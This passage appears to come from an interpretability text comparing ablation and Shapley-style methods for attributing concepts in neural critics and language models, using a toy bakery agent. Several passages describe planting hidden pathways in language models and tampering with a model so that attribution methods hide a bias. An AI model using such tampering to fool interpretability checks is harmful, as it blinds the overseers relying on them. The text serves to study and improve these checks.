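Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how an altered state can give the expected result for the wrong reason. It has four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units. The units are ReLUs, which output zero whenever their total input is negative:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

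The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn B into A, the patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
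| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states have positive scores, but from different units. The first patched state gets its whole score from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state, so its score doesn't show that the patch found what makes a state an A. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The second patched state gets its score from unit 1, as the first natural A does, so the patch doesn't always work through a hidden pathway, although Grant and colleagues write as though it does.

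They also report that moving the patched states to the nearest point between the two natural A states removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that the patch worked only by leaving the natural range. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both patched states, and its score is 0. However, it is also the average of the two natural A states, so the network doesn't classify even an average A as an A. The check removes both the effect that used a natural unit and the one that didn't, so it can't distinguish them.

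The gated critic also has a hidden pathway. Its term max(0, C − P) works like a ReLU that was inactive throughout training and becomes active when a researcher removes paying.

An altered state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call dormant changes. Their example adds a third class, C, and a context value, v, to the network. The output for A is unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3. The output for B is always 0.25, and the output for C is unit 3 plus v minus 1. The highest output wins, and A wins a tie with B. For the first patched state, A and B both get 0.25 and C gets v − 0.5, so the network answers A until v passes 0.75 and C after that. In natural states unit 3 is 0, so C gets only v − 1 and can't win until v passes 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only at v = 0 would see nothing wrong, but at v = 1 the patched network answers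 C, which no natural state would produce at that value. The second patched state keeps unit 3 at 0, so it doesn't have this problem. Testing in more contexts helps, but Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test them all.

### When an unfamiliar state does no harm

Some unfamiliar states are harmless. If the next layer only adds two numbers together, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes nothing downstream, even if that pair never occurred in training. Pushing a ReLU's input from −1 to −3 also has no effect, since the output is 0 both times. Grant and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a layer's output depends only on whether a number is positive. In natural states, the size of that number may vary with some other variable. Swapping a large positive value for a small positive one then creates a new combination but leaves the output unchanged.

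This last case is more reassuring for classifiers than for critics. A classifier gives the same answer as long as the state stays on the same side of its decision boundary, but a critic outputs a quantity, so a half-point shift in the score changes the attribution by half a point. The other two cases apply to both. For example, a critic of V = 5C doesn't depend on paying, so silencing paying can't give a misleading score.

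Whether a shift does harm also depends on the claim the measurement is meant to support. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a" pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway that does it. A hidden pathway is enough to support the weaker claim, but it undermines the stronger one. From the gated critic's attribution of 12.5, one can correctly predict that its agent won't steal when its card fails. But that attribution would be wrong as an account of how the critic scored ordinary purchases, because the aversion to theft played no part in those scores.

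So the size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions on Google's Gemma 3 at two neighbouring positions in the text. They moved the internal states about equally far from normal but had very different effects on the model's expressed confidence. The paper concludes that general disruption can't explain its results. That is reasonable, but one shift might have activated a hidden pathway while the other fell in a direction that later layers ignore.

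Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They intervened to change a pronoun or make a verb agree with a different noun. When an intervention succeeded, they reran the model with each later neuron held within the range it had in natural runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer shrank by more than its typical natural size, they counted the success as dependent on unnatural activity. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were dependent in this sense for any model and task.

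The exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions in its search. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement depended on unnatural activity. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism. They also planted hidden pathways in the models and let ordinary DAS search for a direction that controlled the pronoun. When the planted pathways drove individual neurons beyond their natural range, between 81% and 100% of the successes relied mainly on those pathways. A researcher who finds "paying" by searching for the direction that moves the critic's score most could have the same problem.

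The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring, but the check can miss most wrong-mechanism successes. It caught 80–94% of them when the planted pathways drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was new. It would catch the gated critic, whose extra unit was always zero in training. In the plain critic, silencing paying pushes nothing out of range, so the check would accept the score of 2.5 for cake without paying, even though no reward supports that score and the reward source would give 8.

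## Choose a replacement that carries no information about the plan

Apart from one café measurement, every ablation of paying so far has set its activity to 0, and other values would have given different attributions. The replacement has to stand for the concept's absence, so it should at least give the critic no information about the plan. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls a method with this property a total ablation. The replacement can be a constant or a random draw, as long as it is statistically independent of the input. Methods that fit the replacement to the rest of the plan deliberately give up this independence.

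Let P(x) be the activity that the concept normally has in plan x, and let V(x, a) be the critic's score for x when that activity is a. The attribution is V(x) − V(x, a), and the four standard total ablations differ only in a:

- Zero ablation: a = 0
- Mean ablation: a = the average of P(x′) over a reference set of plans x′
- Resample ablation: a = P(x′) for a plan x′ drawn at random from that set, with the score averaged over many draws
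- Optimal ablation: a = the constant that minimises the average loss between V(x′, a) and V(x′) over that set

The loss measures how far the altered output is from the original. For a critic, the squared difference between the two scores is a natural choice.

In the bakery, half the plans have paying at 1 and half have it at 0, so the mean is 0.5. The attributions of paying in the plan with both concepts are:

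| Method | Paying becomes | Plain critic | Gated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Resample | 0 or 1, equally often | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Optimal | 0.5 (plain), 0.96 (gated) | 1.25 | 0.48 |

For the gated critic, the largest attribution is 26 times the smallest, although the critic and the plan are the same throughout.

### Zero is a value like any other

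Zero ablation represents a concept's absence as zero output. There is a good reason to do this in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, because each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zeroing a component's output is therefore equivalent to deleting the component, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed offset.

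But the later components were trained on the complete total. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its mean and its deviation from that mean on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The mean is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any of them, and removing it can only disturb the components that rely on it.

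Language models have a few activations with very large, nearly constant values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these act as built-in offsets for the attention mechanism. Versions of GPT-2 that had explicit offsets from the start never developed them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that setting these activations to zero severely degrades a model, whereas setting them to their means does little harm.

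Training with dropout can make zero a neutral replacement. Dropout sets random parts of the network to zero at each training step, so the rest of the network learns that a 0 may carry no information. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation is accurate in such a network. However, retraining an existing critic with dropout would produce a different critic. It would also tend to spread each job over many components, which makes any one of them look less important.

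The bakery critics had no such training. Paying was 0 in half of their plans, and in those plans the agent bought nothing. For these critics, 0 means "no payment", which is specific information about the plan.

### Averages and borrowed values

Mean ablation sets the concept to its average amount, which may never occur. The bakery agent never made half a payment, and the gated critic treats half a payment as half a theft. With more dimensions, the mean can be even less meaningful. If an agent represented the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, their mean would be the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day.

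The result also depends on how common the concept is. If 95% of the plans in the reference set involved paying, the mean would be 0.95, and the plain critic's attribution for paying would fall from 1.25 to 0.125 with no change in the critic. A concept that has the same strength in every plan gets an attribution of exactly 0. If honesty were equally active in every plan an agent made, its attribution under mean ablation would be 0, however much it added to each score. Resample and optimal ablation have the same problem, because they would replace the concept's value with an identical one.

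Resample ablation avoids impossible values by substituting real ones. It does for a concept what the interventional Shapley method does for an input. However, Grant and colleagues proved that the combination of a substituted value with the other values may never occur naturally. In the bakery, half of the draws leave the payment at 1 and change nothing, while the other half produce cake without payment. The gated critic's 6.25 is the average of 0 and 12.5, and no single draw gives a value close to it.

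How much harm this does depends on how similar the plans are. Li and Janson tried resampling on two sets of prompts. The loss was fairly low on the set where every prompt followed the same template, such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18". It was fairly high on the other set, where the sentences had different structures and a borrowed value often clashed with the words around it.

### Deletion and spoofing

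Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can change a model's output. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts new information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one. Or the new information may contradict what the other components carry, so that the model behaves as it never did in training.

Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs, relies on one component to tell them apart, and labels each with complete confidence. If the classifier lost only that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 50%. The loss, which they measure by KL divergence (a comparison of two probability distributions), would then be about 0.69. If they instead copied in the component's value from the other input, the classifier would be certain of the wrong label, and the loss would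 be infinite.

The copied value in this example produces a state within the training distribution, so spoofing does not require an out-of-distribution state, and such a state involves no spoofing if it changes nothing downstream.

In the bakery, deletion alone would leave the plan's score at 5. Every plan with cake also had a payment, so a critic that lost the payment signal but made good use of the remaining signals would infer the payment from the cake. All of the gated critic's 12.5 is therefore spoofing, because the 0 indicates that the agent won't pay.

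The 12.5 is still the right answer if the question is how the critic would score theft, but Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without this component.

### Why the best constant gives the smallest gap

They start from the idea that all total ablations delete the same information. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The ablation that does the least damage therefore gives the best estimate of the damage caused by deletion alone.

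Li and Janson measure damage by the ablation loss gap, which is the altered model's average loss minus the intact model's. They compare outputs with the intact model's own output, so the intact model has a loss of 0 and the gap can't be negative. Let g(a) be the gap when the constant a replaces the component, and let a* be the constant that makes g smallest. Now take any total ablation, with a replacement A that may be random. Since A is independent of the input, the cases in which A happens to equal a contain the usual mix of inputs, and their average loss is g(a). The overall gap is then an average of such values:

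gap = E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

The inequality holds because an average of g can't be lower than g's smallest value. It covers zero and mean ablation because a constant is independent of everything, and resample ablation because it draws its plan independently. The proof fails without independence, since a replacement that copied the component's original value would have a gap of 0.

For the gated critic, setting paying to a value a between 0 and 1 lowers the score of the plan with cake by 12.5(1 − a) and raises the score of the empty plan by 2.5a. With squared error, the gap is

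g(a) = ½[156.25(1 − a)² + 6.25a²]

which is smallest at a = 25/26, or about 0.96. The gap is 78.1 for zero ablation, 40.6 for resampling, 20.3 for the mean and 3.0 for the best constant. For the plain critic, a change in paying has the same effect in both plans, so the best constant is 0.5, the same as the mean. Li and Janson show that this holds more generally. Under squared error, the mean is the best constant if the output depends linearly on the component and the strength of that dependence is unrelated to the component's value. Otherwise the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

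There is no formula for a* in a large network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They acknowledge that the result can still spoof, because a component that always carries precise information may have no value that means "unknown". The gated critic has this problem, since 0.96 means "almost fully paid", which is nearly right for one plan and wrong for the other.

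They also acknowledge that the fitted constant may activate dormant mechanisms, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because unused mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. The pathways Liu and Chen planted are a reason for more caution, since a fitted constant might activate one just as a fitted direction did.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using a name-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". They ablated 156 components one at a time: 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 12 MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

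For the median component, the optimal-ablation gap was 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap, 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap and 17.7% of the resample-ablation gap. If the argument about spoofing is right, almost nine-tenths of the zero-ablation gap for a typical component was unrelated to the information the component carried.

They then checked each method against counterfactual ablation, which takes its replacement from a rewritten prompt with different names. They consider it probably the best of the earlier methods when a suitable rewrite exists. Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the components by importance. The correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal.

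This supports optimal ablation's ranking of the components, but the sizes of the gaps are less certain. For the median component, the optimal gap was 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the mean over all components was 0.0035 for the optimal gap and 0.0296 for the counterfactual gap. The two methods must therefore disagree widely on some components, and nobody knows the true value for any of them.

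### From a loss to a signed score

An attribution has a sign, and a misleading replacement can move the score in either direction, so the smallest change in score is not necessarily the most accurate. This differs from a loss gap, which such spoofing can only increase, so a smaller gap is closer to pure deletion.

Minimising the change also pushes attributions towards zero. If a researcher fitted the constant to a single plan, the best constant would be the concept's existing value, and every attribution would be 0. Fitting it to many plans prevents this but still biases attributions towards zero, most strongly where the critic's score is most sensitive to the concept. In the gated critic, a change in paying moves the score five times as far in the plan with cake as in the plan without. Squared error therefore weights the two plans 25 to 1, so the best constant is 25/26 of a full payment.

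As a result, optimal ablation assigns paying a value of 0.48 in the gated critic and 1.25 in the plain one, so a researcher comparing the two would conclude that paying matters less to the agent that refuses to steal. The loss gaps rank the critics the other way, at 3.0 for the gated one and 1.6 for the plain one, because they include the empty plan, where adding 0.96 of a payment raises the gated critic's score by 2.4. A loss gap can show how much a critic relies on a concept across its plans, but not whether the concept raises or lowers the score of a particular plan.

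Averaging attributions causes a different problem, because positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose a concept can have strength 0, 1 or 2, each equally often, and each unit adds 2.5 to the score. In a plan where its strength is 1, resampling gives attributions of 2.5, 0 and −2.5, which average to 0. Attributions can also cancel across plans. In an additive critic, a concept's mean-ablation attribution is its weight times its activity minus its average activity. Those differences add up to zero over the whole reference set, so every concept's average attribution is zero. With the plain critic, for example, the concept of paying has an attribution of 1.25 in the plan that has it and −1.25 in the plan that doesn't. Similarly, if disliking X helps a plan to fight X and hurts a plan to have dinner with X, the two effects could cancel in an average.

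A researcher can avoid this by keeping the attribution for each plan and draw, and reporting the attributions' average size alongside their signed average. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two scores for a similar reason. One favours methods that find the parts of a model that improve its performance, and the other favours methods that find any part with a strong effect on performance, good or bad.

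### How much the choice matters in newer models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits, small sets of components responsible for a task, in five models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Their main experiments used zero ablation. They concede that zero is "an arbitrary value to the model", so they repeated the tests with mean ablation. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuits.

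Their conclusions were the same under zero ablation and mean ablation. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks damaged the task about as much as ablating another task's circuit, while neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. Some effect sizes did change. For one set of neuron circuits, the extra damage from ablating a task's own circuit rose from 29.4 percentage points under zero ablation to 36.1 under mean ablation.

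Other studies that removed only a few parts also found that different replacements gave similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of maths problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 points when the replacements were zeros and by 36.3 when they were means. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the responsible heads returned it to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt.

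Part of the explanation is that the mean is sometimes close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in seven models. In the five whose average activations were close to zero, the two methods' results had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In Gemma and GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlations were 0.766 and 0.541. The differences in some newer models may therefore be smaller than the large ones Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small.

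The choice matters more when researchers keep a small circuit and ablate everything else. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function, which it had found by replacing activity with values from an altered prompt. When it replaced activity with mean values instead, the circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that some methods for finding important parts of a model do well when the other parts receive values from another input, but not nearly as well when they are set to zero.

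Zeroing everything outside a circuit can also make the circuit look better than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one group of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept 69.9% of the model's accuracy when all other heads were zeroed, but removing that group lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that the other heads may have been redundant or interfering.

Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits using three kinds of replacement. Circuits found with counterfactual values did best, and those found with means or optimal constants scored about the same. But the tests also used counterfactual values, which favoured circuits found in the same way. The researchers had built a known circuit into one small model, so they could check the results against it. On that model, the basic search method scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with counterfactual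 values, where 1 is perfect.

Ablating one concept in a plan is more like removing a few heads than like removing everything else, which is encouraging. But most of these comparisons are about accuracy, and two methods can be highly correlated without giving the same numbers. In the bakery example, mean ablation gives each critic half the attribution that zero ablation does, so both methods rank the critics the same way by how much they depend on paying, but they give different sizes for that dependence.

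A constant that works well on average may also fail in rare cases. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand for the name-completion task. They ablated all the other heads, using means, resampling or optimal constants, and checked whether the circuit gave the same answers as the full GPT-2 small. With each method, the circuit agreed with the model more than 91% of the time when the model was right. But when the model was wrong, the circuit made the same mistake in 15.2% of cases with means, 40.6% with resampling and 10.0% with optimal constants.

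The model was wrong on fewer than 1% of the prompts, so a constant could fit well without preserving its mistakes. A constant fitted to all of an agent's plans would similarly suit the common ones, but a safety researcher may care most about a rare plan, such as one that includes a lie nobody would detect.

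## Choose a replacement that fits the rest of the plan

A total ablation replaces a concept without regard to the rest of the plan, so it can leave the critic with a combination it never learned to score. Conditional ablation makes the altered plan resemble plans from training. To do this, a researcher needs to know which concepts occur together, either from the training record or from a model trained on it.

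There are two ways to do it. The researcher can redraw the concept, which means keeping the rest of the plan and drawing a new value for the concept from those that occur alongside it. Or the researcher can redraw the rest, which means fixing the concept as absent and drawing everything else from plans that lack it. If P is the concept's activity, R is the rest of the plan and E is an average over draws, the attributions are

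redrawing the concept: V(P, R) − E[V(P′, R)], with P′ drawn from p(P | R)

redrawing the rest: V(P, R) − E[V(0, R′)], with R′ drawn from p(R | P = 0)

In the bakery agent's training, cake and paying always occurred together. Redrawing paying while keeping cake at 1 therefore always gives 1, so the plan stays the same and paying gets an attribution of 0. Fixing paying at 0 and redrawing the rest always removes the cake, so the score falls to 0 and paying gets an attribution of 5. The plain and gated critics give the same results because both redraws produce only plans that occurred in training.

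Two other critics that fit the training record make it easier to judge these numbers. One is V = 5C, which ignores paying, and the other is V = 5P, which ignores cake. The attributions of paying are:

| Method | Plain | Gated | V = 5C | V = 5P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cake, set paying to 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Redraw paying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redraw the rest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Any method that scores only training plans gives the same result for all four critics, because they agree on those plans. Such a method avoids errors from a critic's untrained behaviour, but it can't show whether the critic uses paying at all.

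### What each redraw gets wrong

Redrawing a concept always gives it 0 if the critic doesn't use it, but can also give 0 to a concept that determines the whole score. When V = 5P, the score depends only on paying, yet paying gets 0 because the cake predicts it perfectly. The method measures only the part of a concept that the rest of the plan doesn't predict.

These attributions also average to exactly zero over the training plans, whichever critic is used, because drawing P′ from p(P | R) gives the redrawn plans the same distribution as the originals, and so the same average score. A researcher who wants to know how much a concept matters overall therefore has to look at the size of the attributions, not their signed average.

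Redrawing the rest of the plan has the opposite fault. It gives paying a value of 5 even when V = 5C, because removing the payment also removes the cake. The earlier comparison with past plans gave the same number, and both methods are useful mainly for finding hidden proxies.

A few exceptions in training would help a lot. Suppose the bakery gives away one cake in ten and the critic has learned the correct score of 8 for a free one. Redrawing paying then changes the plan in one draw out of ten, so the attribution is 0.1 × (5 − 8) = −0.3. But the critic has now seen cake without paying in training, so the researcher can set paying to 0, keep the cake and get 5 − 8 = −3. When training includes the right comparison, it is better to make it directly than to average over every replacement that fits.

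### The conditional Shapley value

Conditional Shapley values, which are the observational ones described earlier, combine several comparisons of this kind. For the plan with cake and paying, the average scores when the unknown concepts are redrawn to fit the known ones are:

| Known concepts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Cake | 5 |
| Paying | 5 |
| Both | 5 |

Paying raises the average by 2.5 if it becomes known before cake, and by nothing if it becomes known after. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, (2.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25. The critic V = 5C has the same four averages, so paying's Shapley value is also 1.25 for that critic.

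Frye and colleagues accept this consequence because they want to measure how much a model depends on the information in each feature. They tested their approach on a drug-use survey, using a model that predicted from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the original model's conditional Shapley values, so those values had identified the informative answers.

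A concept's effect on the score can be the opposite of what its correlation with the score suggests. Another of their datasets has two features that can be thought of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. Patients who get more treatment die more often, but among equally ill patients, more treatment makes death slightly less likely. The conditional method gave treatment a positive share of the model's accuracy, while the interventional method gave it a negative share. Frye and colleagues count the negative share as an error, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain accuracy. However, paying accompanies high rewards but lowers them, much as treatment accompanies deaths but makes them less likely, and a researcher could not learn from a positive share that paying lowers rewards.

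### Learning what fits

A researcher can find matching examples in the data when there are only a few yes-or-no features, but there may be no matches when there are thousands of features. Frye and colleagues therefore developed two ways to learn the conditional averages.

The first method uses a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data. One part compresses a complete example into a short code, another turns the code back into an example, and a third predicts the code from an incomplete example. To fill a gap, the researcher samples a code that fits the known features and decodes it. The second method trains a surrogate, a network that predicts the original model's average output directly from an incomplete example.

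The evaluation measured the squared error between each method's estimates and the model's actual outputs. This error can't reach zero because incomplete inputs don't fully determine the output.

| Data | Values drawn independently | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
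| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

On the drug survey, the surrogate's error was close to the lowest possible, which can be calculated for that survey and is 0.0436. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many evaluations of the original model. But each new critic needs its own surrogate, whereas one generative model can be used with every critic that scores the same plans. A surrogate also returns only a number, so the researcher can't see what assumptions about the missing concepts produced it.

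*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports problems with both methods. The generative model's examples may change features that were supposed to stay fixed. For example, if the plan must include cake, the model might still generate one without it.

Yeh and colleagues object that a surrogate with enough flexibility memorises its training examples. They prove that it reaches the lowest possible training error by averaging over the training examples that match the known features. If every plan has a unique strength for each of its concepts, any one concept identifies the plan, and whichever concept becomes known first gets all the credit. In a plan with ten concepts that scores 5, against an average of 2.5, each concept would then get 0.25 regardless of what it does. They concede that limits on the surrogate's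 flexibility may prevent this. The errors in the table were measured on data held out from training, which suggests that those surrogates did more than memorise examples.

### Weighting scores by how common the plan is

Yeh and colleagues propose a different remedy, the joint baseline. It replaces missing features with fixed baseline values, as an ordinary ablation does, but multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the altered input:

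v(S) = V(x with everything outside S set to its baseline) × p(the same altered input)

Here S is the set of known features. An input that never occurs has a density of zero, so the model's output for it has no effect. Yeh and colleagues prove that only this formula satisfies a list of conditions, including one that limits how much a change to the model in rare regions can alter the result.

They tested it on a census model they had biased by sex. They retrained the model so that sex had the opposite effect on its predictions for unrealistic inputs, while its predictions stayed the same for more than 99% of test cases. The measured importance of sex fell sharply under the ordinary baseline methods and by more than half under the conditional ones, but only slightly under the joint baseline. In the surrogate's case, however, they had tampered with the surrogate itself. Such tampering is a danger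 if someone wants to hide a bias, but less of a danger for a researcher who trains the surrogate.

The joint baseline explains the score multiplied by the density, not the score itself. For the bakery plan, with the empty plan as the baseline, this product is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, so each concept gets a Shapley value of 1.25. If only one training plan in ten had involved cake, each would get 0.25, even with the same critic. Adding 10 to every score would then turn 0.25 into −3.75, although it wouldn't change which plans the agent prefers. This is a serious drawback for critics such as reward models, whose scores often have no meaningful zero.

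Taufiq and colleagues give a starker example, in which two independent features have standard normal distributions and the model outputs exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so multiplying it by the model's output cancels the x₁ terms. A version of the joint baseline that averages over many baselines then gives x₁ no credit, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

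In an image test by Yeh and colleagues, the joint baseline also did worse than the ordinary one at finding the pixels that drive the model's output. They removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under the curve of the model's output as it fell, where a smaller area is better. The ordinary baseline scored 0.504, the joint baseline 0.549 and the surrogate 0.556. The joint baseline did best when they instead measured output times density, the quantity it is designed to explain.

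### Restricting evaluation to familiar inputs

The compromise by Taufiq and colleagues, called ManifoldShap, takes the interventional method and discards any combination outside a region Z that the data support well. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic inputs can define Z. For a set S of known features,

v(S) = E[V(X) | features in S set to their values in x, and X in Z]

In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.85 and the model used only the first. Across 500 data points, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature higher for 4%, the conditional method for more than 30% and the interventional method for none. After the model was changed outside the region containing 99.9% of the data, the interventional method ranked the wrong feature higher for more than half the points, and ManifoldShap for about 10%.

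The researchers also built a classifier for real criminal-justice records that used only race on realistic inputs and two irrelevant columns on unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The interventional, conditional and joint-baseline methods ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. The test favoured ManifoldShap because the researchers had altered the classifier exactly where their method discards inputs, whereas a critic's errors don't line up so exactly with an estimated boundary.

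In the bakery, ManifoldShap scores only the two training plans, so paying gets 1.25 again, even if V = 5C. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero if the features don't affect each other and Z allows every combination of the values in each feature's permitted range. Grant and colleagues found that swaps stay within a set of states only if the set also allows every such combination. If Z does this and contains all the training plans, no swap can leave it, so the restriction does nothing. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply when the restriction rules out any swaps, which is when a researcher would want the restriction.

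Taufiq and colleagues argue that non-zero credit can be justified here. A second model could equal the first inside Z and zero outside it, and would then depend on the supposedly unused feature. They say zero credit would be misleading because nobody can distinguish the two models within Z. This is consistent if the researcher cares only about familiar inputs, but what the bakery agent does when its card fails is a question about an unfamiliar plan. Enlarging Z brings the results closer to the interventional ones, but also makes them more dependent on untrained behaviour.

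### Keeping edited internal states realistic

Interpretability researchers have the same problem with a network's internal states. Grant and colleagues address it while using DAS to search for the directions that carry a concept. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for edited states that are far from a target. The target is the average of natural states that have the combination of values the edit is meant to produce. If h is the edited state and t the target,

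loss = ½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t)

The cosine measures how closely h and t point in the same direction.

Grant and colleagues tested a version of this loss on simulated states with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. A small network sorted the states into ten classes. When they searched for a feature using only the network's answers, the distance between edited and natural states was 0.032. With the new loss alone it was 0.007, and edits gave the intended answer in 99.9% of cases instead of 99.7%. Directions found with the new loss also worked better on classes left out of the search. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of the loss to the usual objective made edited states more realistic without reducing accuracy.

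The bakery agent has no natural states that include cake but not paying, so there is nothing to average into a target. Even when a target exists, it may be a poor one, like the average A state that scored 0 in the four-input network of Grant and colleagues. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller distances reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't remove it.

Another approach limits the edit to directions in which natural states vary. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) erases concepts this way. For each state, it finds the nearest natural neighbours and the main directions in which they differ. It then works out which change would make the concept harder to detect, keeps only the part along those directions, takes a small step, and repeats the process from the new position. Across 119 combinations of models and concepts, this generally removed more of the target concept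 than unrestricted steps did for the same amount of damage to other concepts.

But it would not separate cake from paying. Suppose the bakery also sells smaller cakes at proportional prices, so that natural plans lie on the line C = P. The unrestricted step lowers only paying, in the direction (0, −1). Projected onto the line, it becomes (−0.5, −0.5), which lowers cake as much as paying. Enough of these steps lead to the empty plan and an attribution of 5, the same result as when the researcher redraws the rest of the plan.

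In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) draw a realistic replacement for one concept at a time. They represent each concept by a vector and train a generative model on the vectors that occur when the concept is present and when it is absent. To edit a concept, they flip its label, draw a new vector suited to the current input and keep all other concepts fixed. The new vector may realistically represent not paying, but combined with the unchanged vector for the cake, it still makes an unfamiliar plan. The method also trains the network so that absent concepts have no effect and the effects of present ones add up. This makes attribution easier, but the attributions describe the newly trained network, not the critic a researcher started with.

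### Generative models of a network's activity

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a model of what a language model's internal states normally look like. They collected one billion states from a Llama model and trained a diffusion model on them, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. To correct an edited state z, they mix it with noise ε,

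noisy state = (1 − t)z + tε

and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. They used t = 0.5. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit.

The largest diffusion model for the 1-billion-parameter Llama produced states that were 0.53 from real ones. By the same measure, two samples of real states were 0.22 apart, and states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder were 1.99 from real ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the diffusion model's states were less realistic, with a distance of 5.93, compared with 2.60 for real states and 6.91 for the autoencoder.

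Luo and colleagues then tested the correction on steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Corrected edits produced more fluent text at the same strength of the intended concept, which suggests that unrealistic states had caused some of the loss in fluency. The test doesn't show that a critic would score a corrected state accurately. The result also may not apply to ablation, which has to keep a concept out rather than add one.

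The diffusion model has no information about which part of the state the researcher meant to change. In the bakery, the edited state has cake at 1 and paying at 0, which is equally far from both training plans. An ideal correction would therefore restore the payment half the time, giving an attribution of 0, and remove the cake the other half, giving 5. The average would be 2.5 for every critic that fits the training record, which happens to match the plain critic's result from ordinary ablation. In a larger plan, many other concepts would fit with paying, so the nearest realistic state would probably be the original, and the correction would undo the ablation.

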